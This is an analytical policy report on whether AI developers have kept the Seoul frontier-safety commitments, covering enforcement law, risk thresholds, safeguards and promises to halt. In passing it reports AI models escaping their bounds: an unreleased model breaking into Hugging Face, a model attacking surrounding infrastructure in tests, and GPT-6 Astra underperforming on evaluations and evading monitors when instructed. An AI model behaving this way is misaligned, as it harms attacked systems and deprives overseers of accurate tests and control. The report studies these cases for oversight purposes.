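Existing law may still apply to a company that misleads people about its promises. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business conduct, and the states have almost identical powers. Soon after the White House announced the companies' AI commitments, the law firm Kelley Drye argued in *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t Just Voluntary* that the FTC could use this power to enforce them. The FTC had already pursued companies that falsely claimed to follow voluntary schemes, such as the Safe Harbor programme for transferring Europeans' data. The same argument should apply to the Seoul pledge, especially where a company has repeated the promises on its own website.

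A deception case would not be easy to win. Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* explains that deception means a material statement, omission or practice that is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. Materiality would be hard to prove, because the FTC would have to argue that a safety framework matters to people choosing a chatbot. The clause on evolving approaches also helps the defence, since a company that openly announced a change would have misled nobody from then on. The strongest case would be against a company that kept claiming to comply after it had stopped.

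Investors who relied on false statements about safety can sue separately under securities law. Courts distinguish testable claims from "puffery", vague boasting that no sensible investor would rely on. A court dismissed a suit over Tesla's self-driving technology partly because it considered words such as "superhuman" too vague, the Daily Journal reports. In a case brought by General Motors investors, however, a judge let key claims go forward in March 2025, without deciding whether the investors were right. GM's subsidiary Cruise had described its cars as having "Level 4" autonomy, a term with a published technical definition. According to Pao and colleagues, that definition gave the court something to measure the statements against.

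By that logic, investors probably couldn't win a lawsuit over a statement like "we develop AI responsibly." They might win one over "we will not deploy a model above this threshold" if the company had defined the threshold and then knowingly ignored it, though the company could reply that it had honestly intended to keep its word when it made the statement. None of these cases involved the Seoul pledge, so this is an argument by analogy.

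The law also gives companies a reason to avoid technical language in public. Pao and colleagues, lawyers at the firm Cooley, advise them to prefer plain wording because it is harder to test against a standard. A signatory that follows this advice lowers its legal risk but makes its safety framework less useful to anyone checking whether it has kept its word.

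## Assessing risk, setting thresholds and reducing risk: commitments I, II, III and V

The lawyers' advice to avoid technical wording matters most for these four commitments, which cover tests, limits and safeguards, because outsiders can't check vague statements about them. The evidence comes from companies' safety frameworks, which contain their plans, and from the system cards or risk reports for particular models, which record what the companies did.

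The wording also varies in strength. The text from the UK and Republic of Korea governments introduces the main duties with "They will", but uses "should" for much of the detail that would make those duties testable.

### METR's survey of twelve frameworks

The best overview of what the frameworks contain is METR's comparison. The first edition, which METR published in August 2024, covered only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. By the update of 9 December 2025, twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework. METR looked for nine elements in each one, marked them present or absent, and printed the passages behind its marks. Two of the nine concern halting and belong with commitment IV. These are the other seven:

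| Element | Frameworks with it (of 12) | Missing from |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, Nvidia |
| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 | Cohere, Nvidia, xAI |
| Full elicitation of capabilities | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |
| Security of model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Mitigations for deployed models | 12 | – |
| Accountability | 12 | – |
| A process for updating the framework | 12 | – |

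These marks are a poor measure of quality. Weight security counts as present for both Nvidia and Anthropic, but METR quotes only one sentence from Nvidia, which promises to restrict access to essential staff at first and to have "rigorous security protocols". The passage from Anthropic names the kinds of attacker the company expects to keep out and describes plans for audits. An absence also doesn't always mean a broken promise, because the pledge allows thresholds that don't depend on capability. Nvidia, for example, rates risk by a model's capabilities, intended use and degree of autonomy.

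The survey is also a year old, and at least two of the frameworks have changed since. It quotes version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, but METR's *Published company policies* lists version 3.0 in February 2026, and the policy has since reached version 3.4. OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). A company's current framework is therefore the better starting point for checking it today, and METR's excerpts can be used to see what has changed.

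### Commitment I: assessing the risks

Signatories promise to assess the risks of their frontier models "across the AI lifecycle", but the only assessment required in every case is the one before deployment. They promise to assess risks before and during training, and to use results from outside evaluators and governments, only "as appropriate", and each company decides what is appropriate.

OpenAI had not released the model that broke into Hugging Face in 2026, so an assessment just before release would have come too late. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that the company's monitoring had concentrated on internal deployments and the largest training runs, and had not covered every run in which a model used tools. OpenAI has since extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations that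 involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, its leading model before the summer. The earlier gap was a serious weakness, but it is hard to call it a breach of commitment I, because OpenAI could say that it had monitored where it thought monitoring appropriate.

Nine frameworks specify when tests take place, some quite precisely. METR quotes Microsoft's promise to look for early signs of dangerous abilities during the first phase of training, after it and before deployment, and at least every six months after that. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy called for a full assessment when a model had at least four times the effective computing power of the last one assessed, or after six months of further improvements. Naver aims to test every quarter, or sooner if performance has grown sixfold. Outsiders can check these promises if the company publishes its test dates.

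G42 presumes that its model is below a threshold if the model scores lower on relevant public benchmarks than another developer's model that is definitely below that threshold. This is a sensible way for a company behind the frontier to save effort, but it depends on someone else having tested the stronger model well.

A test run on schedule can still give the wrong answer, because results depend on how hard the testers try to draw out what the model can do, which is called elicitation. If a company tests a model that it has trained to refuse questions about pathogens, the model will score badly and look harmless, though a user who found a way round the refusals would get much better answers. A proper test removes the refusals, supplies useful tools and gives the model as much help as a real attacker could. OpenAI promises in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) to test a version that hardly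 ever refuses, and it treats any single result as a lower bound on what the model can do. Five of the twelve frameworks contain no such promise, so reassuring results from those companies deserve less trust.

Even careful elicitation may fail if the model holds back. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, reports that the model could deliberately underperform in evaluations without its monitors noticing. OpenAI had pushed the model to do this, so the result doesn't show that the model tends to do it unprompted. It still weakens commitment I, which assumes that a company can find out what its model can do by testing it.

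Outside evaluators are a partial remedy. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would work inside the company to examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Commitment I does not require anything so thorough. A signatory could run one quick test on a model that refuses harmful requests the week before launch, publish a paragraph about it and claim to have kept the commitment.

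### Commitment II: what a good threshold needs

Commitment II and its footnote contain seven separate tests. Only the first two are firm undertakings.

| Test | Strength of wording | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| The company has set thresholds for intolerable risk | "will" | A list of thresholds in the framework |
| It checks for breaches and monitors how close a model is | "will" | Results for each model, including how far it is from the threshold |
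| Trusted actors had a say | "should"; home governments "as appropriate" | Names of advisers and what they changed |
| The thresholds fit relevant international agreements | "should" | The agreements the company considered |
| The company explains how it decided on them | "should" | Reasons for drawing the line at that point |
| It gives examples of intolerable situations | "should" | Specific scenarios |
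| It is possible to assess whether a model has crossed them | "should", in a footnote | Named tests and the results that would count |

Most of the twelve frameworks pass the first test in some form, but Cohere's is doubtful. METR found that it concentrates on malware, child sexual exploitation, discrimination and insecure code. The framework has no capability threshold and does not focus on the catastrophes that other companies' thresholds describe.

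Monitoring how close a model is to a threshold is meant to give a company time to prepare, but OpenAI's experience with Astra suggests that this time can be short. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out that Astra had reached its "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks, the higher of two. It had reached that conclusion the night before, from evaluations over the previous few days. By 1 September, it had concluded that Astra had reached the threshold.

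OpenAI deserves credit for the speed of its announcement, but the warning came late. In April 2025 the company had written that it expected to update its framework before any model reached a Critical level, and in August 2026 it was still working on the rewrite.

It is much harder to verify that trusted actors gave input on the thresholds. OpenAI says in its framework that it takes feedback from academics, independent experts, an industry body and the American government "where appropriate", but it does not record what any of them advised. xAI is more specific about one test, a set of biology and chemistry questions that it developed with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. In Axios's *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), a White House official said that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration of its plan to delay Astra. That notice was useful,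 but telling a government about a decision is different from consulting it about a threshold.

A threshold at nearly any level would pass the test on international agreements. The obvious agreements to apply are the treaties banning chemical and biological weapons, to which all the signatories' home governments belong. These treaties forbid the weapons but don't specify how much help an AI model may give a novice before the risk becomes intolerable.

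OpenAI explains its choices more fully than the pledge requires. It tracks a capability most closely if the possible harm is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do without frontier AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It counts a harm as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. These criteria explain its choice of capabilities better than they explain its exact thresholds.

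The commitments also allowed OpenAI to drop its threshold for persuasion. The company's 2023 framework had one, but *Updating our Preparedness Framework* moved those risks to other policies, such as restrictions on political campaigning. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, called the reasoning "entirely unpersuasive" and pointed to the old Critical level, which described a model able to talk almost anyone into acting on a belief. The change seems compatible with the pledge because OpenAI announced it and gave a reason. OpenAI has since added a related risk, harmful manipulation, to a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which also has risk tiers for cyber offence, loss of control and weapons of mass destruction. The EU's code of practice names the same four risks, so regulation probably explains the addition.

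Meta's examples of intolerable situations are among the most concrete. One is a model that can break into a fully patched corporate network from start to finish without human help, for much less than criminals would charge.

### How much different thresholds let outsiders check

OpenAI, Microsoft and Magic have each drawn their lines in a different way, and an outsider can check different things in each case.

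OpenAI has two levels, down from four in 2023. A model at "High" makes existing routes to severe harm significantly easier, and one at "Critical" creates a new route to such harm with no ready precedent. In biology, a model reaches High if it meaningfully helps a novice (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) create a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can engineer a dangerous agent without human intervention once connected to the right equipment.

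Outsiders can compare these descriptions with the evidence OpenAI publishes, and it published a fair amount for Astra. A model reaches Critical for cyberattacks if it can find and exploit "zero-days", or previously unknown flaws, of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general instruction. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI then built a new test from twenty more recently disclosed serious flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra did far better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two previously unknown flaws in the process. In trials led by experts, it also took over a computer through a hardened browser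 and gained full control of a hardened operating system.

A browser and an operating system probably do not amount to "many" critical systems if one reads the threshold literally. OpenAI took the cautious view, but the same wording would have let a less careful company argue that its model was still below the threshold. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, pointed out that the framework gives no details of the capability tests. OpenAI therefore decides afterwards which results count as a breach, and the footnote's test is only half met.

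Microsoft's four risk levels, from low to critical, make it easier to see when a model is approaching the limit. For weapons of mass destruction, a model is low risk if it offers only public information and medium if it gives some help to someone with a doctorate who is working on a known threat. It is high if it meaningfully helps such an expert with a new threat, or someone with a science degree with a known one. The critical level covers highly dangerous new threats, or a significantly easier path for people with little skill. Microsoft promises safeguards that keep the risk at medium, so if it reports that a model has moved from low to medium, readers know that the next level would exceed the limit. But the boundaries depend on the difference between "some assistance" and "meaningful uplift", and Microsoft says it prefers qualitative thresholds because they are flexible.

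Magic chose a number. If one of its models scores above 50% on LiveCodeBench, a public set of programming problems, at the end of a training run, Magic must add a full system of dangerous-capability tests and planned mitigations to its policy before substantial further development or public deployment. Anyone with access to the model could run the benchmark and dispute the result, which is far more than outsiders can do with "meaningful uplift". But the 50% mark doesn't measure danger. It is a tripwire that tells Magic when to start looking for danger, and good programmers are not necessarily good at attacking power stations. Magic's descriptions of the dangers themselves are qualitative, with a few figures, such as a tenfold fall in the cost of finding zero-days. (xAI also uses numerical limits, which bear on its decisions to release models.)

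A numerical threshold is the easiest kind to check but also the easiest to set at the wrong level. Describing a harm instead is closer to what people fear, though it leaves more to the company's judgement. The most useful threshold would describe the harm and specify, before testing begins, which results would show a breach. The EU's code, as quoted by METR, moves in this direction by requiring companies to define measurable risk tiers based on capabilities, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

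Most thresholds compare the help a model would give a criminal with the help available elsewhere, but companies define that baseline differently. OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline for biology, and Google DeepMind assumes a world without generative AI, so both baselines are fixed. Amazon asks whether a model adds materially to other publicly available research or tools, and Meta's most serious threshold applies to a model that would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe. On a natural reading, Amazon's and Meta's baselines rise whenever a rival releases a dangerous model. Each company could then release an equally dangerous one without crossing its threshold, and so could every company after it. The pledge permits this, although it seems contrary to the purpose of having a threshold.

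### Commitment III: reducing the risk

In commitment III, companies promise to "articulate" how they will identify and apply mitigations that keep risks within their thresholds. Strictly speaking, a clear plan fulfils this commitment, and the duty to carry out the plan comes from commitment VI. Readers can check a company's framework to see whether the plan exists, and its system card to see whether the safeguards worked on a given model.

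All twelve frameworks describe mitigations for deployed models, but capability thresholds can't be used to judge whether those mitigations are enough. Training a model to refuse to design cyberattacks does not remove its ability to design them, so the model remains above the threshold. The company therefore needs a second standard for deciding when the remaining risk is low enough. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and Google DeepMind asks whether they have reduced it to "an acceptable level". Microsoft's promise to bring the risk down to medium is somewhat better, because it refers to a published scale. A company can define a capability threshold precisely and still have almost complete freedom to decide whether its safeguards are sufficient.

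Astra again shows how much a company can disclose. Its safeguards included:

- training to refuse harmful requests, which raised the refusal rate on OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model past its safeguards) from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 91.5%;
- stricter refusals for accounts that OpenAI considers risky;
- limits on who can use the most advanced cyber abilities;
- automated monitors that can stop a task if the model appears to act without permission.

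OpenAI also ran a test modelled on the Hugging Face incident, with its usual safeguards removed. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding infrastructure in 56% of trials, and Astra never did. This is good evidence that the mitigations helped, but outsiders cannot tell from it how much risk is left. Astra still failed to refuse 8.5% of the jailbreak requests, and OpenAI has not published an estimate of how many of those the other layers would catch. OpenAI itself judged the safeguards sufficient, although it also found that Astra could sometimes evade its monitors when instructed to carry out sabotage.

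OpenAI's 2025 framework also left a gap at Critical, its highest threshold. It did not specify safeguards for Critical models and required the company to halt development until it had specified them.

The other mitigations depend on the security of the model weights, because a thief who has the weights can run the model without the monitors and retrain it to stop refusing. Eleven frameworks cover weight security, and their plans vary with the kind of attacker the company has in mind. xAI says its security is sufficient against a motivated non-state attacker. Microsoft aims to protect high-risk models from most cybercrime groups and insiders. Google DeepMind recommends much stronger security for a model that could fully automate its AI research, but adds that the whole field would have to adopt it.

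The details of these plans can weaken them considerably. At Meta's critical level, protection against theft extends only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable", so cost can limit security where the danger is greatest. G42 has four levels of security, but it promises to resist determined thieves with state support at both the third and the fourth, so it is hard to see what the fourth adds. The security part of Commitment III covers only *unreleased* weights, so it doesn't apply to models that a company has released for anyone to download.

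### Commitment V: continued investment

Under Commitment V, companies promise to "continually invest" in their ability to carry out the first four commitments. They should have processes for monitoring whether mitigations remain adequate and for adding more when needed. They also promise to contribute to best practice, standards and science, and to take account of them.

Commitment V is the hardest of the eight to break. It sets no minimum budget or share of staff, and no baseline from which investment must grow. A company could cut its safety budget by 90% and truthfully say it was still investing. One research paper or a seat on an industry committee would count as a contribution. A signatory would more or less have to stop all safety work to break the promise beyond dispute, and public documents would be unlikely to show that it had stopped.

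According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its catastrophic-risk assessment team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says that the team remains. Even if the report was right, the change would not clearly breach commitment V, which does not specify how a company should organise its staff. OpenAI could reply that other teams had taken over the work, though a reader might still reasonably worry about the change.

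OpenAI has also provided one of the few useful measures of investment. In August 2026 it estimated that its new monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored, though the share varied widely between tasks. If every signatory published a figure like this each year, along with the number of people working on risk assessment, outsiders could at least see whether investment was rising or falling, which would make Commitment V easier to check without changing its wording.

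### The governments' promise of shared thresholds

Governments were also supposed to have a part in setting thresholds. Alongside the companies' pledge, ministers at the summit planned to develop shared thresholds for severe risk. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul Summit*, governments would develop proposals with companies, academics and civil society for discussion before the French summit. Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, said companies would set the thresholds beyond which they wouldn't release a model, while countries would work out together where risks become severe.

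The plan addressed a gap that Tech Monitor had noted when the companies signed: nobody had agreed on a common and precise definition of the thresholds. The plan would also have produced an international agreement that mentioned AI, so the requirement that thresholds fit such agreements would have had a practical effect.

The Paris summit in February 2025 produced no shared thresholds, and the companies then published their own. Governments have since acted separately and set quite different rules. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. OpenAI's framework sets its threshold at death or serious injury to thousands of people, or at financial damage hundreds of times greater than California's figure. The EU's code requires companies to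 define tiers of risk but lets them decide where to set each one.

Some of the pressure for a common standard now comes from the companies. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed "a starting point for shared AI safety standards" in *People must remain in control of the future*. Two and a half years earlier, ministers in Seoul had set out to agree on thresholds within nine months.

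## The promise to halt when risks cannot be reduced: commitment IV

Governments never agreed on shared thresholds, so each signatory's own thresholds determine when commitment IV applies. This commitment is the best-known part of the pledge because it contains the promise to stop. Its three sentences require quite different things of a company.

### What the three sentences require

The companies first promise to "set out explicit processes they intend to follow" if a model's risks "meet or exceed" the thresholds. A company keeps this promise by publishing a procedure, so anyone can check its framework for one.

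Under the ordinary rule, a company's procedure must let it continue developing and deploying a model "only if they assess that residual risks would stay below the thresholds". A very capable model can therefore go ahead if its safeguards are good enough. The company has to predict, before many people have used the model, how well those safeguards will hold up. It also makes the assessment itself, so if it honestly concludes that the risk is low and turns out to be wrong, it has still followed the rule.

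The last sentence contains the halting promise. "In the extreme", the companies "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot apply mitigations that keep the risks below the thresholds. None of the other seven commitments forbids anything. The promise doesn't depend on what a company writes in its framework, so a signatory that never published one, such as Z.ai, is still bound by it. But a company that hasn't set the thresholds required by commitment II has nothing to measure its models against, so its promise has no practical effect.

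The ordinary rule covers a company whose safeguards aren't ready yet, and the halting promise covers one that has no adequate safeguards to apply. It is unclear whether "cannot" means that nobody knows how to make the model safe, or that the work is possible but would take, say, two years and a great deal of money. The ambiguity has limited importance because the ordinary rule also bars a company from proceeding if it could apply the safeguards but hasn't.

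The meaning of "develop" matters more, but the pledge does not define it. The word could cover starting a training run, continuing one, teaching a finished model to use new tools, or all of these. It can hardly cover safety research on the model, because the company could not then find the missing mitigations. A sensible reading is that the company must stop making the model more capable but may continue studying it. G42's framework makes this distinction by calling for a pause on "further capabilities development".

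A company could also abandon the dangerous model and train another just like it. Commitment IV refers only to "a model or system", so the company could argue that the pledge applies to each new model separately. Anthropic closed this gap in its 2025 policy by promising not to train models of "comparable or greater capabilities" until its security was sufficient.

The pledge also doesn't say whether "deploy" includes internal use. If it means only public release, a company could keep the promise while its own staff used a dangerous model every day. Internal use is a real danger, since the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework required a safety review before large-scale internal use of models that could automate AI research.

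A halt has no time limit and lasts until the company can bring the risks below the threshold or until it moves the threshold. Commitment IV also doesn't require a company to tell anyone that a model has crossed a threshold or that it has stopped work. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute was still urging OpenAI to promise to notify the authorities when a model crossed a threshold.

### How the promise sounded in May 2024

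The governments' press release made the halting promise sound a little firmer than it is. In its summary, the UK government said companies would not develop or deploy models "if the risks cannot be sufficiently mitigated", which suggests a general standard for sufficient mitigation. Further down, the release correctly tied the promise to the thresholds, but a reader would have to know that the companies set those thresholds themselves.

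Yoshua Bengio welcomed the companies' commitments to "halt their models where they present extreme risks" until they could make them safe. His description is more demanding than the pledge, which allows a company to release a model that Bengio would consider extremely risky if the model falls below the company's own risk threshold. It is milder in one respect, because he described a temporary halt, whereas the pledge includes the words "at all".

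Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, was more careful. She welcomed the companies' agreement to "set out such red lines", which is an accurate description of what they promised, and said international agreement on where to draw the lines was vital.

### A worked example

xAI's 2025 framework is the easiest one to use for an example because it contained numbers. According to METR, the company had a set of restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and it would deploy a model only if the model answered fewer than 1 in 20 of them, or less than 5%. This limit also suits the pledge's idea of residual risk, because safeguards can lower the share of questions that a model answers.

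Suppose a new model answers 7% of the restricted questions at the end of training. The company adds filters and trains the model to refuse more often, and the rate falls to 3%. The result is now under the limit, so the ordinary rule allows the company to deploy the model.

If the safeguards don't work and the rate stays at 7%, xAI's framework would bar the company from deploying the model but not from training it further. Under the halting promise, xAI would also have to stop developing the model if it had run out of ideas for mitigations.

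Finally, suppose the company raises its limit to 10% without changing the model. The model still answers 7% of the questions, so it now passes, even though it is as dangerous as before.

Whether the company has broken its word depends mainly on when it raised the limit. The pledge refers to "pre-defined thresholds", which most naturally means thresholds set before the company knew the model's score. If it chose 10% after seeing the 7%, it fitted the threshold to the model, which looks like a breach even if it announced the change. If it had raised the limit a year earlier because many of the "restricted" questions turned out to be in school textbooks, the change would be legitimate. An outsider therefore needs the dates of the change and the first test result. The framework's list of revisions usually gives the first date, but outsiders can learn the second only if the company discloses it.

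Even with a fixed limit, a model can pass by luck. Suppose the test has 200 questions, and the model would answer 7% of such questions in the long run. It would still score below 5% about one time in ten. A company that ran five versions of the test with fresh questions and reported only the best result would have about a 40% chance of passing.

xAI's other limit was easy to check but far too lenient. It required a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a test of whether models lie, so a model that lied in 49% of cases would have passed.

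### How the frameworks wrote the promise

METR's December 2025 survey found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve published frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft had both. Eight of the twenty signatories had no framework, so only these six had written conditions for halting both development and deployment.

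| Company | Halts deployment | Halts development | What the framework provided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Withdraw the model or delete its weights; pause training of equally capable models |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Pause both until mitigations catch up with the risk |
| G42 | Yes | Yes | Restrict deployment if safeguards against misuse fall short; pause capability work if security does |
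| Meta | Yes | Yes | Do not release at "high" risk; stop development at "critical" |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Hold back a "High" model until safeguards suffice; halt development at "Critical" until it has specified safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | Go ahead if it judges the risk acceptable |
| Amazon | Yes | No | Do not deploy until it has found and applied adequate safeguards |
| xAI | Yes | No | Deploy only below numerical limits |
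| Naver | Yes | No | Deploy only if safeguards have proved effective |
| Magic | No | Yes | Halt if danger tests aren't ready in time; pause "in the worst case" |
| Nvidia | No | Yes | Have ways to pause "when necessary" |
| Cohere | No | No | – |

A framework that promises to halt only development or only deployment falls short of the pledge, because a promise not to "develop or deploy" naturally means doing neither. Under its framework, for instance, Amazon could keep making a model more capable while it looked for safeguards.

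Microsoft's clause was the closest to the pledge. If the company found a risk it could not sufficiently mitigate, it would pause both development and deployment until safeguards had improved enough to deal with it. The clause made no exception for cost or competition. Anthropic's version was more detailed. If the company couldn't put the required protections in place immediately, it would try temporary measures that offered the same assurance. If those failed, it would replace the model with a less capable one or, if the problem was security, delete the weights.

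Nvidia's clause was the weakest. The company promised early detection of risks "coupled with mechanisms to pause development when necessary", but did not specify what would make a pause necessary or who would order it.

Some of the six fuller promises are also weaker than a "yes" in the table suggests. The passages METR quotes from Google DeepMind describe when the company will go ahead, so readers have to infer when it would stop. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision, "including accepting any residual risks".

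Meta's framework had an escape route similar to the last step of the worked example. If a model appeared to make a catastrophe possible, Meta would pause development and investigate whether other barriers remained, such as a terrorist's need for a laboratory. If it found one, it would add new scenarios to its framework, reassess the model and assign it to the appropriate level. It is reasonable to look for such barriers, but this process allowed Meta to revise its thresholds after a model had apparently crossed one.

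METR counted xAI's limits as conditions for halting deployment. But the Future of Life Institute's reviewers concluded in July 2026 that xAI had no procedure linking a breached threshold to a deployment decision, and that the thresholds were effectively non-binding.

### Anthropic drops the unconditional promise

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) called the policy a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risks acceptable. On 24 February 2026 the company replaced it with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a complete rewrite. This was the most important change to any signatory's halting clause, because Anthropic had been the first major company to adopt such a policy.

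The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The most demanding safeguards are now in the second group, as recommendations. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), still current in early December, the company says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic's main reason is competition. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. Anthropic conceded that this situation had "not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

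Anthropic gave three further reasons when it announced the rewrite. One was that it was hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to prove that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also took so long that more powerful models were available before they ended.

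Another reason was that Anthropic had hoped its thresholds would prompt governments to act, but policy had moved towards competitiveness and growth. The last reason was the difficulty of meeting the higher safety levels. The research organisation RAND had described its strictest standard for protecting model weights as "currently not possible" and likely to require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have formally kept its promise by writing easier requirements for those levels, but it thought this would go against the policy's purpose.

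These reasons are serious, but Anthropic's own account also contains evidence that the old approach, a hard rule, got results. The company credits the earlier policy with pushing it to build better filters against biological and chemical weapons, and it put those filters into use in May 2025. Anthropic replies that one company could manage those safeguards alone, but may not be able to manage the next ones.

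An appendix on competitors contains what is left of the promise to delay. It applies to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation appears to have doubled the pace of AI progress. The appendix commits Anthropic to delay in two situations:

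- Anthropic has such a model, or will soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk. It will then match or exceed their protections, and delay if it needs time to do so.

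In any other situation, Anthropic would "strongly consider" a pause. The appendix therefore contains no firm promise to pause in a close race with at least one careless rival, which is the most likely situation and the one where pausing would put Anthropic at the greatest disadvantage. Anthropic's chief executive has written that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so clear evidence of a safe lead will be hard to find.

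The appendix may already matter. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic disclosed in its stock market prospectus on 10 November 2026 that it had judged the AI research threshold met. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. In a document dated a day earlier, it had concluded that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible, but together they suggest that Anthropic expects fairly soon to have a model that the appendix covers.

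The new policy does make it harder for Anthropic to quietly use competition as an excuse. If its case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models pose anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a governance body, must both approve the risk report. If Anthropic also judges the industry-wide risk to be high, the report must compare Anthropic's safeguards with its rivals' and list what the company has done to warn the public and press for regulation.

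### Rivals in the other frameworks

OpenAI had introduced a condition about competitors ten months before Anthropic did. When it published the second version of its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it said it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (*OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements*, 2025). It said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it did not meaningfully add to the overall danger, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

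This change is narrower than Anthropic's, because OpenAI kept its rule on halting development at the Critical threshold. Under the exception METR proposed in 2023, a company would openly admit that continuing was no longer safe, whereas OpenAI could use its exception while maintaining that nothing had become more dangerous. By August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting the framework.

Google DeepMind and Meta compared themselves with other developers in their 2025 frameworks too. Google could accept its security for a dangerous model if it matched the security of other models with similar capabilities. Meta's test of whether a model "uniquely" enabled a catastrophe depended on what rivals had released.

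In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all "weakened or voided" promises to pause unilaterally, in some cases by adding conditions about competitors. It urged Google to reverse its "backsliding". Its reviewers thought the changes had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* pointed out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and its panel includes prominent researchers with similar worries. That is a fair caution about the panel's judgements, but anyone can confirm the main fact in Anthropic's case by comparing the two policies.

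Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind all expressed support for a possible pause in the first half of 2026. The institute noted that each had made this conditional on companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping together on terms that everyone could verify. None of them offered to stop first, although in Seoul each company had made its own promise to halt without mentioning what the others might do.

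The law is moving the other way. Under the EU's code of practice, participating companies may proceed with a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable, which is close to the pledge's ordinary rule. California's SB 53 requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, so a halting clause in a framework has legal force. That probably also gives cautious lawyers a reason to recommend weaker clauses.

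### Does a weaker clause break the pledge?

It helps to judge a company's written framework separately from its conduct, because a company might delete the required procedure and never build a dangerous model, or keep a perfect procedure and ignore it.

The case against Anthropic's rewritten policy is mostly about written procedures. Commitment IV requires a procedure under which the company proceeds only if residual risk stays below its thresholds. Under the new policy, Anthropic explains whether the benefits of its models justify the risks, and a model could pass that test without the protections that Anthropic recommends for the industry. The promise to halt also has no exception for competition, although METR had already proposed one. The clause allowing approaches to evolve refers to developing science, which fits Anthropic's trouble with biology tests much better than its fear of being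 overtaken by competitors.

Anthropic has a decent, coherent defence, though the wording of commitment II counts against it. A company chooses its own thresholds, and the pledge lets it base them on "estimates of risk" and other relevant factors. Anthropic could define intolerable risk as the danger to the world as a whole, including what its rivals would do if it stopped. If a pause would leave the most reckless developers in the lead, going ahead might be safer. But commitment II concerns "severe risks posed by a model or system", and a rival's recklessness does not reduce the danger from Anthropic's own model.

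The company can also point out that it was open about the change, since it published its reasons and its policy page links to every recent version with the changes marked. Rewriting a policy is not the same as releasing a model that should have been withheld. Anthropic is still a signatory, so the Seoul promise still applies to it, whatever its own policy now requires. That is limited comfort, though, because employees deciding what to do with a model are more likely to consult the company's policy than a two-page text from 2024.

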